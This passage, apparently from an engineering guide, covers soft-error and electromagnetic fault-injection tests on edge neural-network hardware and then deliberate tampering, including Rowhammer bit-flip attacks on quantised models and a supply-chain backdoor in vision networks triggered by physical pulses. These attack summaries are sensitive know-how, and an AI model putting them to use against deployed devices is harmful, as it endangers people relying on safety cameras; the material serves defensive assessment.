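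The neural network had the highest error rate, 3.2 times the average rate of silent corruption, because it kept the chip's memory and arithmetic units busy. But 96.12% of its silent corruptions were tolerable because they left the digit unchanged. Across the five programs, most runs with silent corruption took about the normal time, so a timeout would rarely have caught them.

Averaged over the programs, the combined cross-section for silent corruption, crashes and hangs was about 1.34 × 10^−9 cm². That gives 17 FIT, or one failure in 57 million hours. The paper states 66.6 million hours, which doesn't match its own figures. For the neural network alone, it reports 2.2 × 10^10 runs between failures, or about 33 FIT at 4.9 seconds a run. Even if all of those failures were silent, the 3.88% that changed the digit would amount to only 1.3 FIT.

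This is encouraging for small devices, but the experiment used a digit reader, which is much simpler than a pedestrian detector. The test software also set up the chip again before each run, so the experiment could not measure how long a corrupted weight would continue to cause errors in a camera that keeps its model loaded.

The GPU tests at ChipIR and LANSCE used larger networks, and some of the images were street scenes with pedestrians. In these tests, an error was critical if it changed any of the network's detections or classifications. The table gives the share of silent errors that were critical, with and without error-correcting codes in the GPU's internal memory.

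| GPU and network | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla K40, YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Tesla K40, Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |
| Tesla V100, YOLOv3, 16-bit | Not tested | 21% |
| Tesla V100, YOLOv3, 32-bit | Not tested | 27% |

Error correction removes many memory bit flips that would have done little harm. The remaining errors come from unprotected logic, and a larger share of them damage a whole block of results, which is more likely to change the network's output. Error correction therefore reduces the total number of errors but raises the proportion that are critical.

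It is unclear whether the number of critical errors also rose. The paper reports that YOLOv1's rate of silent corruption was "21%" less with error correction than without it. Taken literally, this would make critical errors six times as frequent as before. If the rate instead fell to 21% of its previous level, they would be about 1.6 times as frequent. On either reading, error correction didn't reduce critical errors for this network.

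The results from Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues don't justify buying a camera without error-correcting memory, because the team deliberately left the GPU's main memory out of the test, and a low-cost device may hold its weights there for weeks. For commercial reasons, they published the GPU failure rates only relative to one another, so the rates can't be converted into FIT. Crashes and hangs were more common than silent corruption in every configuration, which makes the safe state for a hung device more important.

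### Tests on edge boards

Neutron tests on edge hardware include a 2022 study of Google's Tensor Processing Units, the family the Edge TPU belongs to. The GAP8 team found that most silent errors leave the classification unchanged, which it describes as consistent with that study.

Badia and colleagues published neutron tests of vision networks on Jetson modules in 2025. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Jetson system in those tests had persistent output errors when its main memory was inside the beam. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* notes that the processor and GPU on a Jetson Xavier NX share one memory chip, so the network is stored there only once.

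Memon and colleagues tested an Ultra96-V2, a small board whose chip combines ordinary processors with programmable logic. They used protons because they were interested in spacecraft. The board classified ten images in random order, in blocks of 100 inferences, and reloaded the model after each block.

In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten images showed a bird. Results kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program reported no error, and the power readings were normal. The scheduled reload ended the observation after about 0.9 seconds, so the test didn't measure how long the corruption would have lasted. A camera that never reloads its model might have kept giving the same answer.

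The board also stopped working seven times. Two stoppages needed only a program restart, four needed a reboot or reset, and one ended after the team turned off the beam and cut the power. All seven stoppages and both cases of wrong answers happened with a wide beam that covered the memory chip and other parts of the board, and none happened with a narrower beam aimed at the processor. The wide-beam runs all came later, after the board had absorbed more radiation, so this difference doesn't prove that the memory was responsible. Still, an assessor reading any beam report should check which components were inside the beam.

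The sea-level conversion doesn't apply directly to these proton results, but Memon and colleagues summarise two neutron tests of related chips. In one, Sabogal and colleagues saw 25 wrong runs and one hang in 75,527 runs, after exposure to 3.49 × 10^11 neutrons per square centimetre. The wrong runs correspond to about 0.9 FIT at sea level. Their system had error-correcting memory and repaired part of its programmable logic while running, so an unprotected board could fail much more often.

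Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a larger board. Of 5,985 runs, 2,886 had tolerable corruption, 46 had critical corruption and 89 crashed. Critical cases made up 1.6% of the silent corruptions. Almost half of the runs were corrupted, so some probably contained more than one fault, and the 1.6% figure may not apply exactly to single neutron strikes.

### Defects, ageing and low voltage

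A beam test typically lasts hours or days and uses a working chip at its normal supply voltage, so it can't show how often chips leave the factory with hidden defects, how they age, or what happens when a motor pulls that voltage down.

To simulate permanent faults in software, testers can hold a bit at 0 or 1 throughout a test instead of flipping it once. Turco describes a public set of 16 networks for such work, with 16,600 injected faults for most models, and focuses on permanent faults that change predictions without crashing the system. The tests show how a network responds to a defect, but the defect rate must come from the chip maker's production and field data.

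The effects of low voltage and heat are easier to test on the device itself. The engineer can run 1,000 stored images while lowering the supply voltage in small steps, first at room temperature and then at the highest rated temperature. The voltage at which a score first differs from its stored value shows the board's margin. Repeating the test on boards that have spent a year in service, or several weeks in an oven, shows whether ageing has reduced that margin.

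The test should compare all the scores, not just the winning class. On the GAP8, about 25 silent corruptions left the predicted digit unchanged for every one that altered it. A tester who checks only the class could therefore miss most early signs of trouble.

### How many trials are enough

The 3/*n* rule that limits a camera's miss rate also applies to injected faults. If each fault has a probability *p* of changing the answer, the chance of seeing no changes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

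(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 256 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 1.2%. The upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure in *n* trials and about 6.3/*n* with two.

If bits in YOLOv8n's weights flip at 168 FIT, 256 clean trials put an upper limit of about 2 FIT on the rate of wrong answers. Lowering that limit to 0.1 FIT would take about 5,000 clean trials. Each trial has to use a new, randomly chosen fault, because running 256 images with the same flipped bit tests only one fault. The image set also has to be large enough to reveal the damage, since a flip that is harmless on 100 images may change the answer on another.

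The same rule applies to a beam test: if no errors occur over a fluence Φ, the cross-section is below about 3/Φ with 95% confidence. Showing that a chip has less than 13 FIT therefore takes 3 × 10^9 neutrons per square centimetre without an error, or about 14 minutes at ChipIR. The rule assumes independent events, so Memon and colleagues count the 39 wrong answers in a row as one event.

### "Fault injection" that only changes the images

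Some papers use "fault injection" for tests that introduce no hardware faults. In *Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection*, Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg (2026) tested three object detectors on a Jetson Nano with degraded pictures, without flipping any bits in the device. A language model wrote descriptions of problems such as fog, glare, blur and camera failure, and an image generator used them to produce 350,751 pictures.

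Pasandideh and colleagues found that GPU use, memory use and temperature stayed stable, and recommended one detector as the strongest candidate for safety-critical use. Stable GPU use is weak evidence of reliability, because these networks do much the same arithmetic whatever the picture shows. The study may be useful evidence about degraded input, but it belongs in a different part of the assurance case from soft errors. An assessor can usually distinguish the two by checking whether the test changed a stored bit or a signal inside the chip, or only the input picture.

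### Field records

The best-known field records come from data centres. Google, Meta and Alibaba have reported silent corruption in their machines. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* cites two further examples from training large language models. Silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and Google reported that such events occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

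Neither these figures nor Meta's counts of affected devices can be converted into a failure rate for a camera. The error patterns may not apply to a camera either. Alibaba found that 72% to 98% of the bit-flip errors in its CPUs involved a single bit, compared with less than 40% in the simulated GPU.

Data-centre operators can record silent corruption because they can repeat a suspicious calculation on another machine. A roadside camera usually keeps neither the image nor a second result, so silent corruption goes unrecorded. A road authority could detect some of it by having each camera save a random sample of images with their scores, then rerunning the images on a healthy device and comparing the scores. This would find persistent corruption but miss most transient errors.

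Such a record would take years to become useful for a strict budget. If 1,000 cameras ran for a year without any persistent corruption, the authority could conclude with 95% confidence that the corruption rate was below about 340 FIT. Showing that it was below 50 FIT would take almost seven years.

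## Testing a device with electromagnetic pulses

A company that buys finished chips can rarely simulate their circuits, and testing with a neutron beam is expensive. Another way to disturb real hardware is electromagnetic fault injection, in which a tester sends a short burst of current through a small coil held close to the chip. The magnetic pulse induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can flip stored bits, delay a signal past its clock tick, or disrupt the control logic.

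### Why laboratories use pulses

Pulse equipment is cheap. According to *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really*, fault-injection devices often cost less than $1,000, so attackers can afford them too. Kučerák and colleagues put the cost per pulse several orders of magnitude below that of neutron-beam testing, so a small laboratory can afford thousands of trials. The laboratory can also aim the pulse by using a motorised stage to hold the coil over one part of the chip, whereas neutrons strike anywhere inside the beam.

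Pulses also cause faults that can't be reproduced by editing weights in software, such as a skipped instruction. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used pulses and lasers to disturb a neural network on a 32-bit microcontroller. According to Breier and colleagues' summary of the results, skipping one instruction could change the network's prediction or cause a persistent error.

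Unlike a beam test, a pulse test doesn't give a failure rate. Magnetic pulses have no natural rate comparable to that of neutrons, because interference from a welder or motor usually arrives through cables and the casing and differs from site to site.

The kinds of failure seen in a pulse test may still occur in service. Kučerák and colleagues cite O'Flynn's argument that pulses cause much the same classes of fault as other disturbances. They also cite a comparison by Hou and others, in which different ways of disturbing edge devices produced overlapping but distinct mixes of failures. A pulse test is therefore good evidence that a device can fail in a certain way, but weak evidence of how often it would fail that way in service.

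### What the routine test leaves out

Most electronic products already go through electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) testing. Immunity testing, one part of this, exposes the whole product to radio fields, static discharges and disturbances on its cables to check that it keeps working. In a pulse test, the tester targets a single chip, often with the casing removed, and tries to cause faults in order to study them.

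Passing the routine test is weak evidence of functional safety. According to Interference Technology's *What is Functional Safety?*, the EU's EMC Directive covers whether a product functions but not functional safety. The test sample is usually a new, fault-free product, and In Compliance's *Discovering EMC’s Role in Functional Safety* points out that it has to pass on only one day, in a benign environment.

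IEC 61000-6-7, from the standards body IEC (2014), covers safety-related equipment in industrial locations. It sets tests for each port, from power inputs to signal cables, and assessors can use it to check a supplier's claims. Its pass criterion, called DS, allows a disturbance to interrupt the safety function if the equipment reaches a defined, detectable state within a stated time. A device with persistent corruption wouldn't meet that criterion, but the tester would notice only by comparing the device's answers with known correct ones. If the test only requires the crossing camera to keep sending results, the camera can pass with a corrupted network.

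Even with better monitoring, testing would leave many input combinations untried. Armstrong and Pissoort (2019), in *Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?*, consider a simple system with four 8-bit inputs and 16 switches. It has 2^48 possible input combinations, which would take 326 days to test at 100 nanoseconds each. Repeating this at every frequency step across one tenfold range of radio frequencies would take about two centuries, with the system exposed from only one direction. A camera has far more possible inputs, since even an 8-bit greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 80,000 bits.

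Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either, so the calculation shows only that immunity testing alone can't prove safety. The practical objections from Armstrong and Pissoort are more useful to an assessor. Standard tests leave out rare disturbances and phones held within 5 cm of the equipment. They also leave out combinations of disturbances, although a radio field can make equipment less resistant to a burst on its power cable. The test radio signal varies in a fixed pattern. In two cases one of the researchers worked on, equipment passed at up to 100 volts per metre but could tolerate only 0.01 volts per metre when the signal varied at a different rate.

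Pissoort and Armstrong describe work at the engineering association IEEE on a standard that doesn't rely solely on immunity testing. The standard IEC 61000-1-2 (2016) treats the length of the test, the number of samples and the variation of settings as ways to increase confidence. A pulse test also shows what the device does once a disturbance has got through.

### The Neural Compute Stick 2 trials

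An earlier two-page paper by Bhasin and others had shown that a series of pulses could cause wrong answers on the Neural Compute Stick 2. In May 2026, Kučerák and colleagues reported tests that used one pulse per trial and followed what happened afterwards. They removed the stick's casing and cooled the chip with a fan, because in early runs the hot chip had slowed itself down and the fault rates had shifted. Each trial had four steps:

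1. A small host computer loaded the network and classified a reference image to confirm that it had loaded correctly.
2. The stick classified 512 images. The pulse came either during this work or before it, while the model was loaded but the stick was idle.
3. The computer compared the accuracy with the normal figure, or recorded that the stick had stopped responding.
4. The computer reloaded the model so that damage couldn't carry over to the next trial.

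The team first ran about 16,000 search trials, guided by a program that favoured settings likely to change the accuracy. Because of this bias, the search trials can't give a fault rate. The team then chose a spot where pulses often changed the accuracy but seldom made the stick hang, and ran 256 trials there for each network and timing. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have 18 and 50 layers. VGG-11, another image classifier, has fewer layers, but some of them are very large.

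| Network | Timing of the pulse | No effect | Silent data corruption | Persistent corruption | Device hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Before inference | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Before inference | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Before inference | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

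The silent data corruption column covers changes in accuracy of 1 to 50 percentage points. VGG-11 normally gets 71% of the images right, so a trial that left it at 25% would count here, even if the damage lasted. The paper also describes some trials in this class as changing the answer for only one or two images, although the paper's threshold for the class is about five images.

Between 18% and 31% of the pulses were followed by persistent corruption, with accuracy staying below 5% until a reload. With 256 trials per setting, each percentage is accurate to within about 6 points, but only for this stick at this spot.

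For 22 of the persistent cases in ResNet-50, the team recorded the network's full output. In 12 of them, many scores reached the limits of the number format and the network gave every image the same class. That class differed from case to case, although the pulse settings stayed the same. In the other 10, the scores stayed within their normal range, so a check for impossibly large scores would miss these cases. The network still used about 350 different classes in them, compared with about 640 before the pulse.

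In these subtler cases, the network agreed with its healthy version on about 23% of the images. A healthy ResNet-50 is right 78% of the time, so roughly 18% of the answers should still be correct. The paper reports 2% to 3% accuracy for this network after corruption, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement figure. Persistent corruption may not always destroy accuracy completely.

The trials don't show whether the pulse damaged the weights, the instructions or the settings, because the team couldn't read them back from the stick.

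### Corruption while the device is idle

Pulses before inference caused persistent corruption in 18% of trials with ResNet-18, 27% with ResNet-50 and 29% with VGG-11. No activations were in use at that moment, so the pulse must have changed something stored on the device.

A check that runs only when the model loads can't detect damage that occurs later. Suppose the device on the brake-disc line verifies its weights at the start of a shift and keeps the model loaded through lunch. If a disturbance corrupts the weights during lunch, the classifier could misjudge castings all afternoon. The device has to repeat the check while the model stays loaded.

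Results can depend heavily on where the tester puts the coil, and those from the chosen spot greatly overstate how easily pulses cause a major failure. When the team sent pulses to 2,750 random points before inference, only 3, or about 0.1%, caused one. The rates at the chosen spot were more than 150 times higher, though this ratio is rough because the random scan may have used a different pulse strength.

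The pulse's position also affected the kind of failure. Pulses near the centre of the chip mostly made the stick hang, while silent errors clustered in two areas on either side. Kučerák and colleagues suspect that the control logic is in the middle, but Intel hasn't published the chip's layout.

Pulses during inference made the stick hang in about 48% of trials when the software queued several requests at once, as a busy production system might, compared with about 25% when it sent one image at a time. Almost every trial that finished also showed some change in accuracy. The accuracy result is less reliable because these trials used only 128 images each and, according to the paper, its threshold for "no effect" doesn't work properly with so few.

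### How far the results reach

All the counts come from one stick. Another stick could have its sensitive spots elsewhere or need a stronger pulse, and the team had no second one to compare it with.

The team also didn't run an equally long series of trials without pulses, though this control would have been easy to add. Some failures could therefore have had another cause, such as a USB problem, but this is unlikely to explain many of them. In a separate check on two days, with 64 trials each day, persistent corruption occurred 10 times on both days. The failures also clustered at particular places on the chip, which a USB problem wouldn't cause.

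Software triggered the pulse with a timing error of several milliseconds, so nobody knows which layer the stick was computing when the pulse arrived. The hang counts also depend on where the pulse was aimed, because the team avoided spots where the stick often hung.

The figures of 18% to 31% are the chance of persistent corruption once a pulse has hit a sensitive spot on an exposed chip. An engineer can't use them on their own in a failure budget, because calculating a FIT rate (failures per billion device-hours) also requires an estimate of how often similar disturbances occur in a factory or a roadside cabinet.

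### Number formats in a damaged memory chip

In February 2026, Breier and the same two colleagues published a comparison of number formats. They stored part of a network's weights in a 4 MB memory chip without error correction, applied one pulse and read the damaged weights back. They then put those weights into the network and ran it on 4,096 images, using an undamaged graphics card. Repeating this for each 4 MB piece of four networks in four formats gave 352 damaged models.

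The pulse never reaches the processor, so the test isolates the effect of damaged weights and can't produce a hang or a corrupted instruction. On average, a pulse changed between 6% and 7.5% of the bits, or at least 2 million bits in each piece, whereas a neutron usually flips one or a few. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these networks would cope with ordinary soft errors.

The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly after damage to its first, middle or last layers. Guessing would give 0.1%.

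| Network and format | 4 MB pieces | Undamaged | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 3 | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.37 |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 6 | 72.6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 53.05 |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 7 | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.20 | 49.10 |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 32 | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.14 | 54.13 |
| VGG-11, 16-bit float | 64 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.84 |
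| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 127 | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The floating-point networks collapsed when almost any piece was damaged, though the last piece of the 16-bit VGG-11 was an exception. In the 32-bit format, about 1.3% of the weights in each damaged piece became "not a number" values, and others became enormous. A similar share of bits flipped in every format, so the difference comes mainly from how flipped bits affect the values in each format.

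8-bit VGG-11 lost almost no accuracy when its middle layers were damaged, staying at about 70%, the result highlighted in the paper's abstract. Damage to the first layers reduced the same network's accuracy to chance level despite the 8-bit format. The 8-bit ResNets did badly when damaged in most positions.

VGG-11 also had an advantage in this test because of its size. One of its layers takes up about 98 MB at 8 bits per weight, and a single pulse changed only about 0.6% of that layer's weights. ResNet-18 fits into three pieces, so each pulse hit about a third of the network. Choosing VGG-11 for its resilience would rarely be practical on a cheap device, because it needs about 128 MB at 8 bits, far more than the internal memory of the STM32N6 or the Edge TPU.

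The damage was also unusually regular. Pulses at the same position corrupted the same addresses day after day, and some overwrote whole rows with a single value. Arranging the weights differently in memory might have put the damage somewhere less harmful. The pieces consisted of weights, so the test probably never damaged the scales that integer weights share. Even so, the results support using 8-bit integers where a designer can choose.

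### Why neither study gives a rule for choosing a network

ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 appear in both studies, but their order depends on the measure.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent corruption on the stick, pulse during inference | VGG-11 (19%) | ResNet-18 (24%) | ResNet-50 (31%) |
| Persistent corruption on the stick, pulse before inference | ResNet-18 (18%) | ResNet-50 (27%) | VGG-11 (29%) |
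| Silent or persistent corruption on the stick, both timings | ResNet-18 (21%) | ResNet-50 (30%) | VGG-11 (44%) |
| Accuracy after damage to the middle layers in the memory chip, 8-bit | VGG-11 (68%) | ResNet-50 (5%) | ResNet-18 (0.7%) |

VGG-11 ranks first or last depending on when the pulse arrives and what the tester counts. Its lead over ResNet-18 in the first row is only 13 trials out of 256, which could easily be chance. The gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 is more convincing because it appears at both timings. The ranking by hangs also changes with timing. VGG-11 hung in 40% of trials with pulses during inference but only 12% with pulses before it, and Kučerák and colleagues have no confirmed explanation.

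The trials on the stick measure how often a pulse causes a failure somewhere in a working device, while the memory test measures how much accuracy remains after heavy damage to a fixed amount of memory. A network could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

Kučerák and colleagues present the choice of network as a way to improve reliability, though they call their ranking a hypothesis that needs further tests. Neither study included an object detector or a two-class crack classifier. A designer with two suitable networks should test both on the intended device, each in its final number format.

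### What to ask a supplier or test house

The tested item should match the order: the same chip, board, casing, firmware, compiled network and number format. *EMMap* (2025), a paper on mapping the effects of pulses on microcontrollers, cites O'Flynn's finding that the physical arrangement of the test strongly influences the faults. A result from a bare development board may not apply to the finished camera. A buyer can also ask for:

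- Results from several units, preferably from different production batches.
- Results from random points across the chip as well as the worst spot, with the number of points and an explanation of how the tester chose the spot.
- Trials with the device busy and with it idle but loaded.
- Trials at the lowest supply voltage the device will meet. *EMMap* cites work showing that a lower voltage makes faults considerably more likely, which matters if a large motor shares the supply.
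- A run of the same length without pulses.
- A comparison of all the scores with stored correct ones, repeated before anyone reloads the model. Without the repeat, the tester can't distinguish a temporary error from persistent corruption.

A test report should give the number of trials with each outcome, including hangs. With pulses applied during inference, VGG-11 returned corrupted results in 89 of 256 trials, or 35%. Another 103 trials hung, and excluding them raises the rate to 58%. Both rates are correct, so a buyer comparing two devices needs to know whether each supplier counted the hangs.

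A supplier may reasonably withhold the exact coil positions and pulse settings, since they would help an attacker. A buyer can judge the test results without them, although an independent assessor may need to see them in confidence.

A buyer with some influence can ask for one more test, in which the whole camera runs with its built-in checks switched on and the tester counts how many persistent corruptions end in the safe state. If the checks catch 100 out of 100, the buyer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 97% of the corruptions this test produces. The device's diagnostic coverage may differ from that figure, because defects, ageing and neutrons may cause a different mix of faults, but a check that fails here still needs fixing before anyone relies on it.

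## Setting requirements against deliberate tampering

A failure budget covers random hardware failures but not deliberate attacks, so the engineer has to write separate requirements against tampering. These requirements depend on who can reach the device and what each person could change.

### Who can reach the device

| Person | Access | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by at a roadside cabinet | The housing, the pole and any exposed cables, usually for a few minutes | The camera's view and the power supply. Memory contents too, if they can disturb the chip, and the model file if a service port is open |
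| Maintenance worker | Keys, passwords, service software and plenty of time | Everything on the device, including the model file, the firmware and the camera settings |
| Someone on the plant network | Every service the device offers over the network, possibly through a remote-maintenance link | The model file, firmware and settings. Memory contents too, if they can run a program on the device |
| Supplier, or someone working there | The training data, the compiler and the update server | The model file and firmware of every unit, before delivery or in a later update |

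Some of these attacks need no computing skill. If a passer-by turns the crossing camera towards an empty pavement, the network correctly classifies the view as "clear". A controller that shortens the clearance from 15 seconds to 10 after ten "clear" results would then take the extra five seconds away from slow walkers.

A maintenance worker who means no harm might get tired of false rejections on the brake-disc line and raise the score a casting needs before the software calls it cracked. If the miss rate rises from 2% to 10%, the line passes 100 cracked discs per million instead of 20, while its output appears to improve. Sylvie Mbayin of the component maker Danfoss gives a similar example in Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, in which someone could alter a farm machine's calibration so subtly that the only symptom is a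 harvest 20% below expectation. She also counts the wiring between a machine's controllers as a network, so a camera without an internet connection may still be open to a network attack.

### Why a failure rate can't describe an attack

Failure-rate calculations assume that faults occur at random, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. In 2019, Rakin and others cut the accuracy of an 8-bit image classifier from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. They needed the network's weights and some sample images to choose the bits. A test with random flips would have correctly shown that this network was very robust to cosmic rays, but would not have revealed its vulnerability to chosen flips.

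An attacker can also choose when a fault occurs. A random transient fault at the crossing will usually occur when no slow walker is on the road, but an attacker who can see the crossing can wait until there is one.

Redundancy is also much less effective against deliberate tampering. Suppose two identical devices at the crossing compare their answers, each has a failure rate of 50 FIT, and a daily test finds any failure. The chance that both fail independently on the same day is about 1.4 × 10^−12. But if someone loads the same altered model into both, they give the same wrong answers and the comparison doesn't detect the tampering.

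The same problem affects a whole fleet. At 50 FIT each, 1,000 cameras would have one dangerous failure about every 2.3 years, whereas a person who can issue a false update could corrupt all of them in a night. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (2025), from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes that wear is very unlikely to stop many lifts or petrol pumps at once, but an attack could hit every unit with the same control system.

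No one can give a credible FIT figure for deliberate tampering. The planned standard EN 50742, which covers the protection of machinery against corruption, instead has designers judge how easily an attack could succeed. Under the draft in CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), they base this judgment on the attacker's capability, the time available and the machine's exposure. They can't dismiss a threat by arguing that nobody is likely to target the machine.

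### Attacks on stored models and compiled code

The 8-bit format protects a network less well against an attacker than against chance. Many networks add a number called a bias to each sum, and 8-bit networks commonly store their biases in 32 bits. The scale of a bias is the weight scale multiplied by the scale of the incoming activations. If these are 0.01 and 0.02, flipping the highest bit after the sign changes the bias by

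0.01 × 0.02 × 2^30 ≈ 215,000

A bit flip in an 8-bit weight with the same scale changes the weight by at most 1.28. The arithmetic then clips the result to the largest or smallest value the format allows, so one channel of the network produces the same extreme output for every image.

Random flips seldom hit a bias. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that 8-bit values made up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the stored bits in six small networks. Their attack targets the remaining bits. The attacker must know the network's structure but not its weights, and flipping any bit of the targeted values is enough.

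In at least 81.5% of runs on each of ten models, ideally placed bit flips reduced accuracy to the level of always guessing the most common class. The successful runs needed a median of no more than 24 flips. One of the ten models is a small network that decides whether a person is in view, a task close to the crossing camera's.

The attacker must be able to run an ordinary program on the same computer as the network. The flips come from Rowhammer, in which repeated access to rows of dynamic memory (DRAM) disturbs bits in nearby rows. Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the attack on a real PC, where the accuracy of ResNet-50 typically fell from 96% to 21%. An attacker can't run a separate program on a microcontroller that runs only one, and Rowhammer doesn't affect the internal memory of a chip like the STM32N6. An embedded GPU module that runs Linux and a supplier's remote-access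 tools is more exposed, so a buyer should require that it run only the programs on an agreed list.

Checking whether activations stay within their normal range did not affect the attack, because 8-bit arithmetic already limits them to nearly the same range. A second network that checked the first one's answers flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't recover the right answers. At the crossing, a flag would be enough because the controller can fall back to a fixed 15 seconds.

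The file a device loads contains more than weights. In *One Flip Away from Chaos* (2024), Gongye and Fei flipped bits one at a time in a compiled digit-recognition network and ran each altered file on an Ultra96-V2, the board that Memon and colleagues later put in a proton beam. About a quarter of the bits (according to the abstract) or a fifth (according to the introduction) caused a crash, a lock-up or a serious loss of accuracy when flipped. One flip in a scale value could reduce the network to random guessing. The file was only 5.8 KB, so instructions and settings probably take up a larger share of it than they would in a detector with megabytes of weights.

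Attackers can also target the program code. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes attacks that flip bits in compiled networks or in the shared libraries they call, which can make the processor follow the wrong path through the program. According to the comparison by Abumandour and colleagues, these attacks don't require the weights, but they do require flipping one exact bit.

Researchers at the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer to GPU memory in 2025, using an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. A single bit flip cut one network's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. The attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's. NVIDIA responded by advising owners to switch on error-correcting memory, which a low-cost device may not have.

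### Hidden behaviour that a physical fault triggers

An attacker may want one particular wrong answer instead of general damage. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection in Embedded Neural Networks* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to hide such an answer in a network until a physical disturbance triggers it. Someone in the supply chain must first alter the training data or the finished weights, and someone near the installed device must later disturb the chip during an inference.

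The tests used an evaluation board with a small ARM microcontroller, and the network classified handwritten digits and small everyday pictures. Between 5.8% and 34.3% of magnetic pulses produced the intended error, and every pulse that did so made the network return the attacker's chosen class. Brief disturbances of the supply voltage were more reliable in most of the tests, with success rates of up to 100%. A low success rate doesn't offer much protection, because an attacker can try again. In one series with a 13% success rate, the first success took a median of six attempts.

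Ordinary acceptance tests wouldn't reveal the hidden behaviour. Without the disturbance, the altered digit readers were still right for 97.4% to 99.4% of images. The team also tried four published methods of detecting hidden triggers:

| Where the trigger acts | Methods that detected it, digits | Methods that detected it, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Results of the first layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
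| Results of the second layer | 1 of 4 | None |

Most of these methods look for a trigger in the input image, and a fault in a later layer leaves the image unchanged.

One countermeasure worked well in a narrow test. The device copied each input value twice, masked each copy with a different random number, and compared the results. Out of 500 pulses, 21.4% set off the check and none produced the intended error. By the 3/*n* rule, the attack's success rate is below about 0.6% for that board and pulse setting. The check covers only the copying of the image, and two matching faults could defeat it.

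This attack is probably not an immediate threat to a roadside camera. The laboratory firmware signalled when the targeted step began, which a product wouldn't do, although Hommes and colleagues argue that a real attacker could manage without the signal. The attack also has to match one chip and one version of the software. The main lesson for a buyer is that good accuracy and a valid signature don't prove that a model is free of hidden behaviour.

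### Simpler attacks are more likely

The equipment for a physical attack isn't especially expensive. *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), estimates that tools that disturb the clock or supply voltage cost $50 to $600, and electromagnetic tools cost $4,000 to more than $10,000. The estimate for electromagnetic tools is higher than the general figure in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really*. The survey also lists attacks on real products, including a smart meter, a Starlink terminal and car control units, so these methods work outside specially prepared experiments.

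Even so, exploiting a default password costs an attacker nothing. In April 2025, someone made pedestrian crossing buttons in several Californian cities play imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Press reports suggested that they got in through unchanged default passwords. The imitations replaced the audio messages that blind pedestrians use, but the signals kept working.

In 2014, with a road agency's permission, University of Michigan researchers gained control of a network of nearly 100 traffic signals through unencrypted radio links and default passwords. The conflict monitors would still have prevented conflicting greens, but an attacker could have triggered them deliberately to leave junctions flashing. Insiders can also have motives to tamper. In 2006, two Los Angeles traffic engineers disrupted the signals at four intersections during a labour dispute.

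Industrial cases follow a similar pattern. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant over its network and tried to reprogram them. A key-operated switch that should have prevented reprogramming was in the wrong position, but the controllers detected a mismatch and shut the plant down. In 2023, attackers took over controllers at US water utilities that were open to the internet, some of which used the default password. KAN adds that a German safety institute analysed a range of machine controls and found many emergency stop functions surprisingly easy to corrupt remotely.

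None of these incidents involved flipped bits in a neural network. This is reasonable evidence that most attackers will use easier methods, but few devices keep the records that would reveal a bit-flip attack. A buyer with a limited budget should first deal with passwords, open ports and unsigned files, then pay for physical fault tests where strangers can reach the device and a wrong answer could injure someone.

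### EN 50742, IEC 62443 and the Cyber Resilience Act

EN 50742 has not yet been adopted. On 5 October 2026, IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported that national standards bodies had the final draft for the last vote. The Machinery Regulation applies 15 weeks after that date. Once adopted, the standard must still be listed in the Official Journal before it gives a presumption of conformity.

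The enquiry draft of December 2025 offers two routes. Approach A sets a security level from 0 to 3 for each safety function. Level 0 is for completely isolated systems, and level 3 is for functions that an attacker could easily reach, for example over the internet. The final text may differ from these requirements:

| Subject | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
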